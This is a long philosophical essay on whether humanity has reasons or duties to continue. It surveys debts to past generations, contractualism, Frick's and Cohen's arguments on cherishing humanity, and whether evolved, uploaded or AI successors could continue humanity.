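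Duties to past generations are owed to people who actually existed. Suppose a woman spent her savings planting oaks for a village that would need the timber in two centuries. If the villagers cut down the saplings for fun, she would have a complaint, even if she were dead. Whether she would have one is less clear if they leave the trees alone but decide not to have children, because a gift does not usually oblige people to produce descendants who can use it.

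Continuing for the sake of past sacrifices also risks further loss. Generals have kept hopeless wars going so that the soldiers already killed would not have died in vain, which only added to the dead. A past sacrifice can be a reason to value what it was for, but it does not by itself make continuing worthwhile. Knutzen is also sceptical of such backward-looking reasons, and thinks that unfinished business matters whether or not those reasons succeed.

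Fanciullo asks how strong such a debt could be. If every future life would fall just short of being worth living, the debt presumably would not require people to keep humanity going. Now suppose that we improve these lives one at a time, until each is barely worth living. If the debt starts to matter only when the good lives balance the bad ones, it adds almost nothing to a concern for welfare. If it can justify some overall misery, there must be an exact point at which the misery becomes too great for it to justify, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to say where that point is.

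This objection may prove too much, because it would also apply to promises. A promise to meet a friend can be reason enough to walk through the rain but not to walk on a broken leg. Nobody can say exactly how much discomfort would justify breaking the promise, yet people do not conclude that promises carry no weight.

The more serious limit is that many debts to people who suffered for posterity have already been settled. Many of these people suffered for their grandchildren, who have long since lived and benefited, and others fought for causes that have already triumphed. A few may have made sacrifices for the species in the very distant future, and new sacrifices can create new debts, but nobody can bind all later generations forever merely by making a sacrifice on their behalf.

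Whether successors could fulfil an obligation to the dead depends on what the dead wanted. Successors might satisfy someone who worked for "whoever comes after us" but might not satisfy someone who worked for human children.

### An extinction that costs nobody anything

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to extinction. In this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection to a principle must be based on what the principle would do to somebody, so it is not enough that it would make the world worse.

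She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or early death, and it would inflict psychological trauma. She thinks contractualists can admit only the last two. People who are never born have no interests that permitting extinction could harm, and the end of civilisation is not bad for anyone unless somebody minds it or suffers from it. In a passage that Torres quotes, she writes that if permitting extinction had no involuntary bad effects on people, "the resulting extinction would not be wrong".

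Finneron-Burns assumes that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that contractualism does not commit her to this assumption, and that nothing in the theory itself rules out a claim to be brought into existence.

Suppose a possible child has some claim to exist. The claims of people who do not want to become parents would surely outweigh it, because having a child against one's will is a very heavy burden. The same is true for the next possible child and the next set of parents. A utilitarian would add together the claims of all the possible children, but Scanlon's contractualism compares one person's objection with another's and does not let many small complaints add up. So even if possible people had claims, a contractualist would find it hard to show that extinction by free choice was wrong.

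Still, an extinction that harms nobody would be very hard to arrange. The last people would grow old with no younger doctors or farmers to look after them. Torres also thinks that knowing humanity was ending could cause a special kind of despair, since people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it was not the end of the world. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, the sole survivor of a plague is distraught with loneliness. David Benatar would welcome extinction, but because the last generation would suffer, he suggests "phased extinction", in which people create some new people so that the population shrinks less abruptly.

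These harms could give people a duty to one another to keep humanity going for now. Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would become despondent and detached from much of what they valued if they knew extinction was imminent. If each generation needs to expect another one, each has an objection to being the last. But the objection is to the despair, so it would not apply to a generation in which everyone really accepted extinction, and Finneron-Burns's argument would then apply again. What would count as everyone's consent is a separate problem.

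### Whether the empty world is a further loss

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres calls this the consensus view. Equivalence views add that nothing else about extinction would be bad. On these views, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be worse than one that left survivors only because of the additional suffering and deaths. Extinction would be bad for the same reasons as a famine or a massacre, but with the largest possible number of casualties.

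One possible reason for this view is that an empty world has nobody in it to suffer from its emptiness, and on this line of thought, nothing is bad unless it harms someone. The view can still count a painless disaster as bad. If a machine killed everyone instantly and without warning, an equivalence theorist who agreed with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies might find nothing to regret, but one who thinks death does harm that person would conclude that the disaster harmed eight billion people.

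Further-loss theorists reply that being extinct is itself bad, in addition to anything bad about how extinction happens. The two sides disagree about extinction by free choice, and Torres thinks they would disagree even if a superintelligent machine had persuaded everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, that it is wrong to have children. Further-loss theorists would still consider the extinction a colossal tragedy, though less terrible than a massacre.

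Writers who think human extinction would be a loss disagree about what would be lost. Some point to happy lives, and some to science, art or moral progress. The survivor in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* mourns the arts and sciences that will end with humanity. Günther Anders thought that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, after which it would be as if they had never existed.

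To defend any of these losses, further-loss theorists have to deny that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. They might point to a couple who knowingly conceive a child who will live for a few weeks in agony. The child is not worse off than it would otherwise have been, since it would not have existed, yet conceiving it clearly makes the world worse. So an outcome can be bad even if nobody would have been better off otherwise. An equivalence theorist can answer that this case at least involves a child in pain, whereas the empty world contains nobody. The example therefore weakens one argument for the equivalence view, but does not show that the absence of happy people is bad.

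The disagreement may come down to whether a loss has to be a loss to someone. If the last copy of a great symphony burned after everyone who knew it had died, some people would think the world had lost something, and others would think there was no loss because nobody was left to miss it. No obvious experiment or proof would settle the question. But even someone who thinks the end of humanity would be the greatest possible loss can agree with Finneron-Burns that it would wrong nobody if everyone freely chose it.

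### What "indefinitely" can mean

Scheffler thinks we have reasons to try to extend the chain of generations "into the indefinite future", a phrase Fanciullo quotes. "Indefinite" can mean endless or without a fixed end date, and the second meaning doesn't imply that we have reasons to try to make humanity last forever.

It may be physically impossible for humanity to survive forever, perhaps because usable energy eventually runs out everywhere. If so, people could at most have a duty to keep humanity going for some time or for as long as possible, since ought implies can.

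Ordinary risk leads to much the same conclusion, whatever physics allows. If every century carried the one-in-six risk that Toby Ord estimates for this one, humanity would have about a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries safely. If people reduced the risk to one in a thousand per century, the chance would rise to 99%. In either case, if the risk never fell further, the chance of surviving forever would be zero. Reducing the risk that much would still be enormously important, even though it would not secure an endless future.

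Similarly, doctors can't make any patient immortal, but that is no reason to leave pneumonia untreated. Mogensen discusses a related mistake, which is to think that extinction at any given time is no great tragedy because the same cause would otherwise have struck a little later. He gives the example of a young person who steps off the kerb and is killed by a bus. If she had survived the crash, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later, but it would be wrong to conclude that she lost only those weeks. We should compare her death with the life she would have had without the crash. Likewise, if a pandemic killed everyone in 2100, we should compare that with a future without the pandemic, which might last another ten million years before ending.

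The fact that humanity cannot go on forever does not make it permissible for any particular generation to stop. If there is a duty to continue, each generation can do its part by raising another, until one finds that it cannot. That generation is excused because it is unable to continue, an excuse its grandparents did not have, since they could have children and look after them. Showing that people may stop earlier would require a different argument, for example that humanity's work was complete or that continuing would burden people too much.

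Even "as long as possible" is probably more than most of the arguments support. Suppose a fixed stock of energy is all that limits humanity's survival, and each person uses the same amount each year. A population of 40,000 could then last 250,000 times as long as a population of ten billion. If their lives were equally good and equally long, both populations would produce the same number of happy lives, so the argument from additional lives would give no reason to prefer the smaller one. The argument from unfinished business would favour whichever population got further with the science. Only Jonas's imperative clearly favours the smaller population, and only if it means that the possibility of responsibility must last for as long as it can.

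The table lists answers to the same four questions for each position. The answers are reconstructions where the original authors did not consider successors or an end date.

| Position | Whose claim is it? | What must continue? | Would a successor do? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional happy lives | Nobody's, unless possible people can have claims | Lives worth living | Yes, if its life were worth living | While more lives would make the world better |
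| Jonas's imperative | Nobody's | Beings capable of responsibility | Yes, if it could take responsibility | As long as possible |
| Unfinished business | Nobody's, though past contributors have a stake | Valuable projects with a goal, such as science | Yes, if it took them over from human beings | Until the projects are complete or can go no further |
| Debts to the dead | Past people who made sacrifices for the future | Generations with lives worth living | Perhaps, depending on what the dead wanted | Until the sacrifices have been worthwhile |
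| Contractualism | People whom an ending would harm | Nothing for its own sake | It would not answer the objection of anyone killed to make room for it | While an ending would have involuntary costs |
| Equivalence view | Nobody has a claim to the species' survival, only to be spared suffering and early death | Nothing for its own sake | It would make no difference to how bad going extinct was for the people who suffered or died | While going extinct would involve suffering or early death |

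## Valuing humanity for its own sake

People could have a reason to keep humanity going even if they owed it to nobody. A forgotten masterpiece in an empty house is worth keeping because of what it is, and several philosophers think the same is true of humanity.

### Frick's argument

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for sustaining the species. One is that more happy people would live. The other, which he favours, is that sustaining humanity is the right response to its final value. His argument has four steps:

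1. Humanity has final value.
2. Responding properly to a thing's final value includes being disposed to preserve it.
3. So people have a pro tanto reason to preserve humanity.
4. Humanity lasts only if each generation raises another, so each generation has a pro tanto reason to do that.

To support the first step, Frick lists what is special about human beings, including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history (quoted in Finneron-Burns). He also imagines generations following one another with no knowledge that earlier ones existed, so that each has to start from nothing. The species would survive, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

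The second step resembles Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves seeing oneself as having reasons to treat it in certain ways, including preserving it. If a man says he values the village chapel but sees no reason to mend its leaking roof, it is hard to believe him. Nebel (2021) explains in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that these reasons depend partly on what people value. A generation that had stopped caring about humanity would have no reason of this kind to continue it. On Frick's argument, it would still have a reason, because humanity's value does not depend on whether anyone cares.

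As it stands, the second step is too general. Nebel points out that a pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but nobody has a reason to hold on to one when a better one is available. Frick's argument requires humanity to be more like a friendship or a great painting, which people care about in a way they do not care about a particular sensation. This comparison seems plausible.

Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and he thinks future lives not worth living would outweigh or cancel the reason to continue. Finneron-Burns describes a case she calls Hell on Earth, in which every human life is wretched. She thinks Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad in this case, whether he regards flourishing as part of what humanity is or as what gives it value.

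As with debts to the dead, Fanciullo sees no principled way to say how much future misery humanity's final value could outweigh. Frick might reply that in a range of mildly bad futures, survival is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Derek Parfit thought something similar about Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, since one more good paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Fanciullo answers that such a range would still have an edge, and that nobody could justify where it was put. But the lack of an exact cut-off is no better a reason to dismiss final value than to dismiss promises.

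Frick's reason also differs from a wish for more people. Suppose that a trillion equally happy people could live either in one generation or over a hundred generations of ten billion each. Unlike the argument from additional lives, Frick's argument favours the hundred generations, because humanity lasts longer. It gives no reason to make any generation larger than humanity needs to continue in good condition. So a childless couple do not fail humanity as long as enough other people have children.

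### Rhinos and jazz

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. In one challenge, he asks why, if it is better to have more generations of white rhinos, it is not also better to have more of them now. A thousand extra rhinos alive today would add as many to the world's history as a thousand born in a later century. Yet people who would hate to see white rhinos die out may be quite content with a healthy herd of moderate size.

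He also asks whether we should regret that the sixteenth century had no jazz. Few people do, but if it is good for jazz to be around for longer, an earlier start would seem as good as a later finish.

Frick replies that people can respond to a thing's final value by cherishing, protecting or savouring it, without being committed to wanting more instances of it. People who cherish white rhinos want calves to replace the animals that die, so that the species continues, but they need not want as many rhinos as possible.

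Value may not increase in proportion to numbers. *Rarity and Endangerment* describes Maria, who sees a young rhino at the zoo and thinks he is wonderful. When the keeper tells her that he is a Javan rhino, one of the last of his kind, she also thinks he is precious. If Maria is right, part of his value comes from there being so few others, and each rhino in a larger herd would have less of that kind of value.

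The same reply works for jazz. Nobody in 1550 could have preserved jazz, because it did not exist yet. Similarly, a father who would be devastated to lose his daughter need not regret that she was not born ten years earlier, because his reason to protect her began only when she came into existence.

This reply is more convincing for people who have something in their care than for spectators. If civilisations on two distant planets both flourished and ended long ago, one after two hundred thousand years and the other after three hundred thousand, Frick's argument does not obviously make the second history better. Lenman may therefore be right that the length of a history does not matter in itself. But Frick is asking what reasons we have, and we are not spectators of humanity.

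### Whether humanity is like a forest

Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's reply is unclear about what people should cherish. There cannot be more than one humanity, because even groups of humans on separate planets would form a single humanity. So when Frick talks about not wanting more instances, he must mean individual humans. But if people can respect the value of humans without creating more of them, they can respect it while the species dies out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

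This is why she compares humanity to a forest, which needs new trees, rather than to the Great Sphinx. If Frick says instead that humanity is something over and above individual humans, she thinks he needs to explain how it could continue without new humans.

She has found a real ambiguity, but Frick can accept the comparison with a forest. A forester who loves an old wood plants oaks to replace those that fall, but she does not fill every clearing, because she wants new trees only for the wood's sake. In the same way, people who cherish humanity can want a next generation without thinking that a bigger one would be better. They don't assume that humanity could continue without new people, so they don't have to explain how it could.

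The comparison also raises the question of how many people are enough to preserve humanity. In a case Finneron-Burns calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* is not yet extinct, but she thinks humanity is over. If she is right, preserving humanity takes enough people to keep up its arts, sciences and institutions, which may be many more than needed to avoid inbreeding.

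The objection is stronger if it concerns how continuing the species affects parents and children. The forester can plant an oak purely for the sake of the wood, but parents who had a child purely for the sake of the species would be treating the child badly, even if it turned out to be happy. Raising a child also takes up much of the parents' lives. Most people who have children want them for other reasons, and humanity continues as a side effect. If too few people wanted children, humanity's final value would be a reason to make parenthood easier long before it was a reason for anyone to have a child they did not want.

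### Cherishing and replacing

If humanity has final value because of its reason, art and moral sensitivity, then beings with more of these qualities might have more final value, and it could seem to follow that we should let them take our place. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known argument against this kind of replacement.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. A woman may treasure her grandfather's watch in both ways while knowing that a cheap new one keeps better time.

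Cohen illustrates the point by contrasting valuing with cherishing, in a passage quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008). Someone who acquires a valuable thing can properly say, "I shall value this until something better comes along," but cannot say the same about cherishing it. A fickle collector might correctly predict that he will lose interest when he sees something better, but he cannot cherish a thing on the condition that nothing better appears, just as a bridegroom who promised to cherish his wife until he met someone better would not be promising to cherish her.

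The argument continues that we can regard something as worth cherishing only if we have some reason to regret its destruction as such. People who care only about the total amount of value never have that reason. By their standards, destroying a fine statue to make a slightly better one is a gain, and keeping the old one would be a mistake. Cohen thinks this treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty.

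If humanity is worth cherishing, being better does not by itself entitle a successor to take its place. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who regards humanity as a passing stage. Someone who says that humanity matters until better minds are ready to take over may value humanity without cherishing it.

Nebel agrees that people should care about valuable things, not just the value in them, but he doubts that this alone rules out replacement. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses, which you value equally and for the same reason. It is not obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful.

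He suggests a different explanation. Some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and events can be good or bad for them. Bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem, and ending a friendship is bad for the friendship. Creating a replacement does not make up for this harm because, according to many philosophers, coming into existence cannot be better for anything than never existing.

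Nebel does not discuss humanity, but his explanation could apply to it. If it does, replacing human beings with equally admirable successors would be bad for humanity, and existing would not be better for the successors than never existing. But this requires humanity to have a good of its own, beyond the good of individual people. Nebel is inclined to think that artworks and ecosystems have such a good, though he does not insist on it. Someone who thinks that only people and animals can be better or worse off still has reasons to protect every living human being, but no further reason of this kind to protect the species.

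Other philosophers explain the reluctance to replace things without giving up the idea that we should produce as much value as possible. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a thing's history can be a source of final value. Successors could not be the people who painted at Lascaux, even if they might paint better. If that history matters, some of humanity's value is irreplaceable. But a sufficiently good successor could still have more value overall, so this explanation supports preserving humanity less strongly than Cohen's does.

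Cohen's bias has limits. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his collected essays, *Finding Oneself in the Other*, describes it as "non-absolute". A commenter on Philosophy, et cetera observes that he can also accept sacrificing one valuable thing to save others that already exist. For example, a librarian who cherished the last copy of a great novel could burn it if that were the only way to save a city from plague. She would be right to regret the loss, and she would still have valued the novel for itself rather than as a container of value.

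How strong the bias should be depends partly on where it comes from. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people's attachment to things that make up part of their lives and the pain of breaking these attachments. Most people are attached to humanity, if only through their families and the places they know, so this is a substantial reason against replacing humanity now. But the reason would weaken if people's attachment faded. Quigley also describes the bias as a reason to keep something when the alternative is somewhat more valuable, so it may not settle what to do about a vastly better successor.

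None of this counts against creating successors to live alongside us. A couple who have a second child have not replaced the first.

### Cherishing and letting go

Someone can refuse to swap a thing for a better one without wanting the original to last forever. Cohen accepted that bonfires and shooting stars by nature disappear. Nebel adds sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements, and thinks we would have no reason to preserve these forever even if we could, though we may still be sorry when they go.

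These examples do not show that people who cherish humanity could let it end, because humanity is not much like a bonfire. A better comparison is with a dying person. A daughter who cherishes her mother would not exchange her for a kinder one. But if further treatment would only prolong her mother's pain, the daughter can agree to stop it, and may do so out of love. People can therefore let go of someone they cherish when continuing would be bad for that person, and in Hell on Earth this would help to justify letting humanity end. But the daughter could not withdraw care from a mother who was well and enjoying her life, so the comparison does not support ending a flourishing humanity.

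A language can end even when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose the last speakers of a language, in a fishing village, love it but raise their children in the national language so the children can find work elsewhere. They do not think the national language is better, and they would not have given up their own for one with a richer vocabulary. They have a reason to keep their language going, but their children's prospects are a stronger reason not to. Because they love the language, they will probably record its songs and teach it to anyone who wants to learn. A government that ended the language by punishing children for speaking it would be discarding it.

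This case is closer to humanity's, because a language survives only if people give it a place in their lives. If nobody wanted to raise children, the burden on unwilling parents could outweigh the reason to sustain the species, even though its members were flourishing. People could then let humanity die out and still value it as much as before. They could not claim to value it that much if they let it die out merely because continuing was slightly inconvenient, just as the villagers could not claim to cherish their language if they dropped it to save the cost of a few schoolbooks.

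A piece of music can end without anything having gone wrong or anyone having to give it up. A listener who loves a Beethoven quartet would be annoyed if the players broke off in the slow movement, even to begin something better, but she would not want them to keep repeating the final chord. Nebel thinks that we can have reason not to cut a performance short, even to make way for another, and no reason to prolong it beyond its proper end. Prolonging it might even be bad for the performance.

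Whether this applies to humanity depends on whether humanity has a proper end. The quartet has one because Beethoven wrote a last bar. Nobody has written one for humanity, which is in this respect more like jazz. Each generation of musicians takes up what the last one played, and jazz is never complete. Conservation biologists face a similar question about other species. *The ethics of species extinctions*, by Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, examines the possible grounds for Michael Soulé's claim that the "untimely" extinction of populations and species is bad. The word allows for timely extinctions, but anyone who thinks humanity's would be timely has to explain why.

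People can cherish humanity and still let it end, provided they don't do so just because something better has come along. Because humanity is valuable for its own sake, they have a strong reason not to discard it, and a slightly better successor would not override that reason. But the reason does not amount to a duty to make humanity last forever. Great suffering could outweigh it, as could the burden on the people who would have to keep humanity going, and it might no longer apply if humanity reached a proper end. None of these grounds for letting humanity end applies while it is flourishing and people are willing to continue it.

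## Humanity as one stage in a succession of minds

Humanity might end by turning into something else, as Latin did. Parents in Gaul and Iberia taught their children to talk as they did, but each generation changed the language a little, and centuries later their descendants were speaking French and Spanish. Nobody decided to stop speaking Latin, and whether it died at all depends on what one counts as Latin.

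According to the stage view, humanity is one phase in a longer succession of minds and need not be the last. The view is hardly controversial when applied to the past. *Homo erectus*, probably an ancestor of ours, lasted for well over a million years, far longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far, and few people think the succession should have stopped there. The view does not imply that any minds that come after us would be better, or that we ought to make room for them.

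### Bridges and children

*Whose Survival?* (Højme, 2019), a critique of transhumanism, quotes Nick Bostrom, who credits Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* and Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* with suggesting that present humanity is "a possibly quite early phase" of evolution rather than its endpoint. Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd that man is a rope stretched over an abyss between the animal and the *Übermensch*, or overman, and that what is great in man is that he is a bridge and not an end. Nietzsche was probably describing a new way of living rather than a new species, and he later mocked scholars who interpreted the overman as a Darwinian idea.

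Højme takes "early phase" to mean that present humanity is only a stepping stone to what comes later. But an early phase can also matter for its own sake.

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years. We are the First Men. Some of the later species evolve, and others are designed by the species before them. The Third Men, for instance, create the Fourth, giant brains that turn on their makers and eventually design the Fifth. The narrator belongs to the Eighteenth Men, who live on Neptune and know that they will be the last.

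By the 1990s some writers expected the next stage to be machines. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Moravec (1994) drew a loose parallel between the development of robots and the evolution of animals. Industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, and the best robots of the day were like simple invertebrates. He thought machines with the senses and movement of reptiles should be possible within the decade, and robots that learned like mammals within half a century.

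Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed Moravec's name for such machines, "mind-children". In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he concluded that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He disliked dividing the future into "us" and "them". He wrote that our minds are the product of every creature that lived and died in the struggle of evolution, and that our job is to see that their work is not wasted.

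Minsky's essay describes two different futures. In one, people replace worn-out parts of their bodies and then their brains until they become machines. In the other, engineers build new minds, perhaps a million times faster than ours, for which half a minute would seem as long as a year does to us. A person who replaces her brain bit by bit may still be the same person, but a newly built mind is not anyone who lived before. If these machines are our children, they are still separate from us, as a daughter is from her mother, though we may get along very well with them.

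The American Scholar's transhumanism essay *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Max More's description of human nature as "just one point along an evolutionary pathway". It also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks the part of us that will remain human through every change is the urge to go beyond present limits. This is too easy a test of whether humanity continues, because any sufficiently restless species would count as human. The test would also exclude most people who are content with their limits.

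### Broad and narrow definitions

Whether later minds would continue humanity or replace it depends partly on what humanity is. Bostrom counts all intelligent life from Earth as humanity because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species tracks "what we have reason to value" (quoted in Finneron-Burns). He thinks it need not be a catastrophe, and might even be very desirable, if people changed so much that they could no longer have children with people like us. He has a point, since few people would say that the ability to interbreed is a main reason humanity is worth keeping.

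Toby Ord includes in humanity any new moral agents that people give rise to, because he values responsiveness to moral reasons. He also says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because its members are *Homo sapiens*.

The two definitions differ on unusual cases. Bostrom's would count Torres's reasoning raccoons as humanity, but Ord's would not, because people did not give rise to them. Bostrom's also includes Torres's murderous machine, but Ord's would include it only if it could respond to moral reasons, which its conduct makes doubtful.

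Bostrom could still call the machine's triumph an existential catastrophe, because he defines the term to include the permanent loss of the potential for desirable development. But then he needs to say what is desirable. Højme asks which values we could share with future kinds of humanity, whose circumstances we may be unable even to imagine, and finds no satisfactory answer in Bostrom's work. Bostrom suggests leaving part of the choice of values to a superintelligent machine and having people review its suggestions. Højme objects that the result would still depend on the same fallible human judgement.

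This shows that a broad definition needs some account of what matters, though not a complete one. A family can recognise that a grandchild has kept up its traditions without having written them all down.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity more narrowly, as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity is extinct in her cases of the last man and woman, the virus that destroys reason, and Hell on Earth, although *Homo sapiens* survives in all three. She doubts that people who worry about extinction would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived.

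The cases show that people want more than the survival of the species, but it is less clear that they show what humanity is. Suppose a world government makes everybody miserable for three centuries, then collapses, and life slowly becomes good again. By Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity ceased to exist and then came back. It seems more natural to say that humanity went through a terrible time. If the virus wore off after ten years, the people who recovered would not be a new humanity either. In both cases we can say that humanity survived, but that its survival was worth little while the disaster lasted.

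The last survivors support her argument better, because their population can never recover. But humanity doesn't stop at an exact number of people, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. She takes this vagueness as evidence that headcount is not what matters.

Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in the definition because of a further case, in which people have copied all their minds into machines, or conscious AI systems carry on human science and art after the last human has died. These machines might flourish, since they would not catch diseases and might have more time than we do for leisure and "robot games". If humanity were only reason, culture and flourishing, it would have survived. Drawing on a distinction from Bernard Williams, she answers that it may not matter from the point of view of the universe which species does the thinking and painting, but it can matter to us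 that our own kind does.

The philosopher Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds this unconvincing. He thinks that if a feeling of kinship is to guide serious choices, such as which policies to adopt, we need a strong enough reason why that kinship should matter to us. Finneron-Burns could reply that kinship often guides serious choices. Parents leave their savings to their own children without looking for more deserving ones. But parents also leave savings to adopted children, which suggests that kinship can rest on a shared life as well as shared biology. So kinship may give people a reason to care whether their successors are their own, without showing that those successors must have human bodies.

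She also concludes that a future of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction, but this does not follow from her definition. When the last member of a family dies, strangers who love the old house may move in, or a developer may knock it down. Most of the family would have preferred the strangers, even though they are not family.

A definition can also miss whether each generation is able to build on the last. Johann Frick imagines generations that know nothing of one another. These people have human bodies and can reason, and in a good century they might make up songs and live happily, and so meet every condition that Finneron-Burns sets. But no generation can finish what another began, and almost nothing passes between them except biological descent. A successful upload would end the biology but preserve the memories, skills and unfinished work.

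### Whether an AI could be one of us

Sauchelli approaches these questions by asking what kind of thing each of us is. Animalists think we are organisms. Supporters of the psychological approach think we are minds, which may depend on a living body but are not identical to it. The two theories disagree when machines keep a body alive after all its mental life has gone. Animalists think the patient is still there, while supporters of the psychological approach think only the patient's body is. Many people believe they would go with their brain if surgeons moved it into another body, which favours the psychological approach.

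Animalism usually holds that we are organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli considers a looser form, in which we are organisms of our species or of any species suitably related to it. He imagines that environmental damage gives all our descendants traits that put them in a new species, but they can still speak some of our languages, enjoy most of our art and improve on our technology. The looser form can count these descendants as some of us.

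The looser animalism has more trouble with artificial parts. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by replacing almost everything else in their bodies with non-biological material. So little of the original organisms would be left that even this view implies we would all have gone extinct, however well the operations went and even if the patients later returned to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and advises them to adopt some version of the psychological approach.

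Animalists hold that no non-biological AI can be one of us. On the psychological approach, the answer depends on what consciousness requires. If it requires living tissue, only an AI with the right biological parts could qualify. But if functionalists are right that it requires only the right functional organisation, a conscious machine with suitable mental states could be one of us, perhaps an exceptionally gifted one. In that case, a pandemic that killed every *Homo sapiens* but spared such machines would not kill all of "us". Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems qualify, because he is not convinced that digital machines can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that people might still owe them moral consideration, as they do some animals.

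This explains what would put an AI in the same category as us, but that is not enough for it to continue humanity. Suppose beings with minds just like ours evolved long ago in another galaxy. If any conscious mind of the right sort is one of us, then they are too. We would then survive human extinction as long as they were alive, even though nothing people had made or learned had reached them.

Sauchelli also assumes that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same entities, and that we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own. On either theory, everyone alive today will almost certainly be dead in two hundred years, but humanity may be thriving. Humanity has always continued through new people. Whether a person would survive an upload matters enormously to that person, but it does not settle whether humanity would survive if everyone were uploaded.

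### When a later stage continues humanity

One account, reconstructed from these cases, is that a later stage continues humanity to the extent that human beings pass on to it what is valuable in humanity, whether by birth, teaching, copying or design. On this account, it replaces humanity if human beings disappear and little of what was valuable is passed on. The raccoons and the distant aliens do not continue humanity because they get nothing from us. The paperclip machine does not either, because it gets our engineering but almost nothing else.

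Continuation is a matter of degree, so people who disagree about what is valuable in humanity will disagree about how far a successor continues it. Someone who values human bodies, as Finneron-Burns does, can accept the account and conclude that an uploaded civilisation preserves some of humanity but loses something important.

| Route | Do people now alive become the later minds? | How things of value could pass on | What could go wrong |
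|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual evolution | No, they die and leave descendants | Birth and upbringing | Small losses could add up over many generations |
| Self-modification | Yes, if each person survives the changes | Memory and character, as well as upbringing | People could remove traits whose value they had not understood |
| Uploading | Yes if people are minds that a computer can run, no if they are organisms | Copied memories, skills and values | The copies might not be conscious |
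| Separately built minds | No | Design and teaching | The builders might pass on only what was useful to them |

Gradual evolution looks the safest of these routes, and some philosophers regard it as harmless in itself. Sauchelli quotes Hilary Greaves, who thinks it would be no cause for concern if our successors evolved into a different species. But small losses in each generation can add up to a large one. If each generation kept 99.9 per cent of what the previous one had cherished and never recovered the rest, parents would notice nothing wrong with their children, yet about 37 per cent would remain after a thousand generations and less than 0.01 per cent after ten thousand.

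A sudden change can preserve much more than a gradual one. An upload that kept a person's memories, values and consciousness would be closer to her than her descendants would be in a hundred thousand years, even if her body were destroyed in an afternoon. Animalists, who hold that a person is a living organism, would still say that she had died. If they are right, uploading everyone might continue humanity and still kill eight billion people, and preserving civilisation would not excuse the killing.

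Minds that people build separately might or might not continue humanity. Engineers might make a mind that knows our history, argues about our unsolved problems and cares what happens to us, and bring it up much as people bring up an adopted child. They might instead make one that is very good at logistics but has none of these traits. Both would be Earth-originating intelligence and would owe their existence to us, but only the first would do much to continue humanity. People could go on living alongside either kind, so neither would have to replace us.

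### Three ways a stage can matter

A stage can have value for what it makes possible, as part of a larger whole, or in itself. A rocket's first stage is valuable only for lifting what is above it, so nobody minds when it drops away. If humanity were a stage in this sense, it would be disposable once its successors were under way. The table, which is also a reconstruction, shows how these kinds of value differ.

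| How the stage has value | Example | If no later stage ever comes | Once a later stage has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a means to the next stage | A rocket's first stage | It has achieved nothing | There is no further reason to keep it |
| As part of a valuable whole | The opening chapters of a novel | It is the beginning of something unfinished | It still contributes, and cutting it would damage the whole |
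| In itself | An evening with friends | It keeps its value | It keeps its value |

A single stage can have value in all these ways. Childhood prepares people for adult life, forms part of a whole life, and is worth having while it lasts. A child who dies at eight never uses the preparation, but her eight years were still worth having.

Kant's 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* recognizes how uncomfortable it is to treat whole generations as a means. Kant thought nature had given human beings capacities for reason that nobody lives long enough to develop fully. These capacities can mature only in the species, over a perhaps incalculable series of generations, each passing on what it has learned. Kant compared the earlier generations to people who toil over a building in which only the last generation will have the good fortune to live. He called this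 strange, but thought it unavoidable if the members of a reasoning species die while the species itself is immortal.

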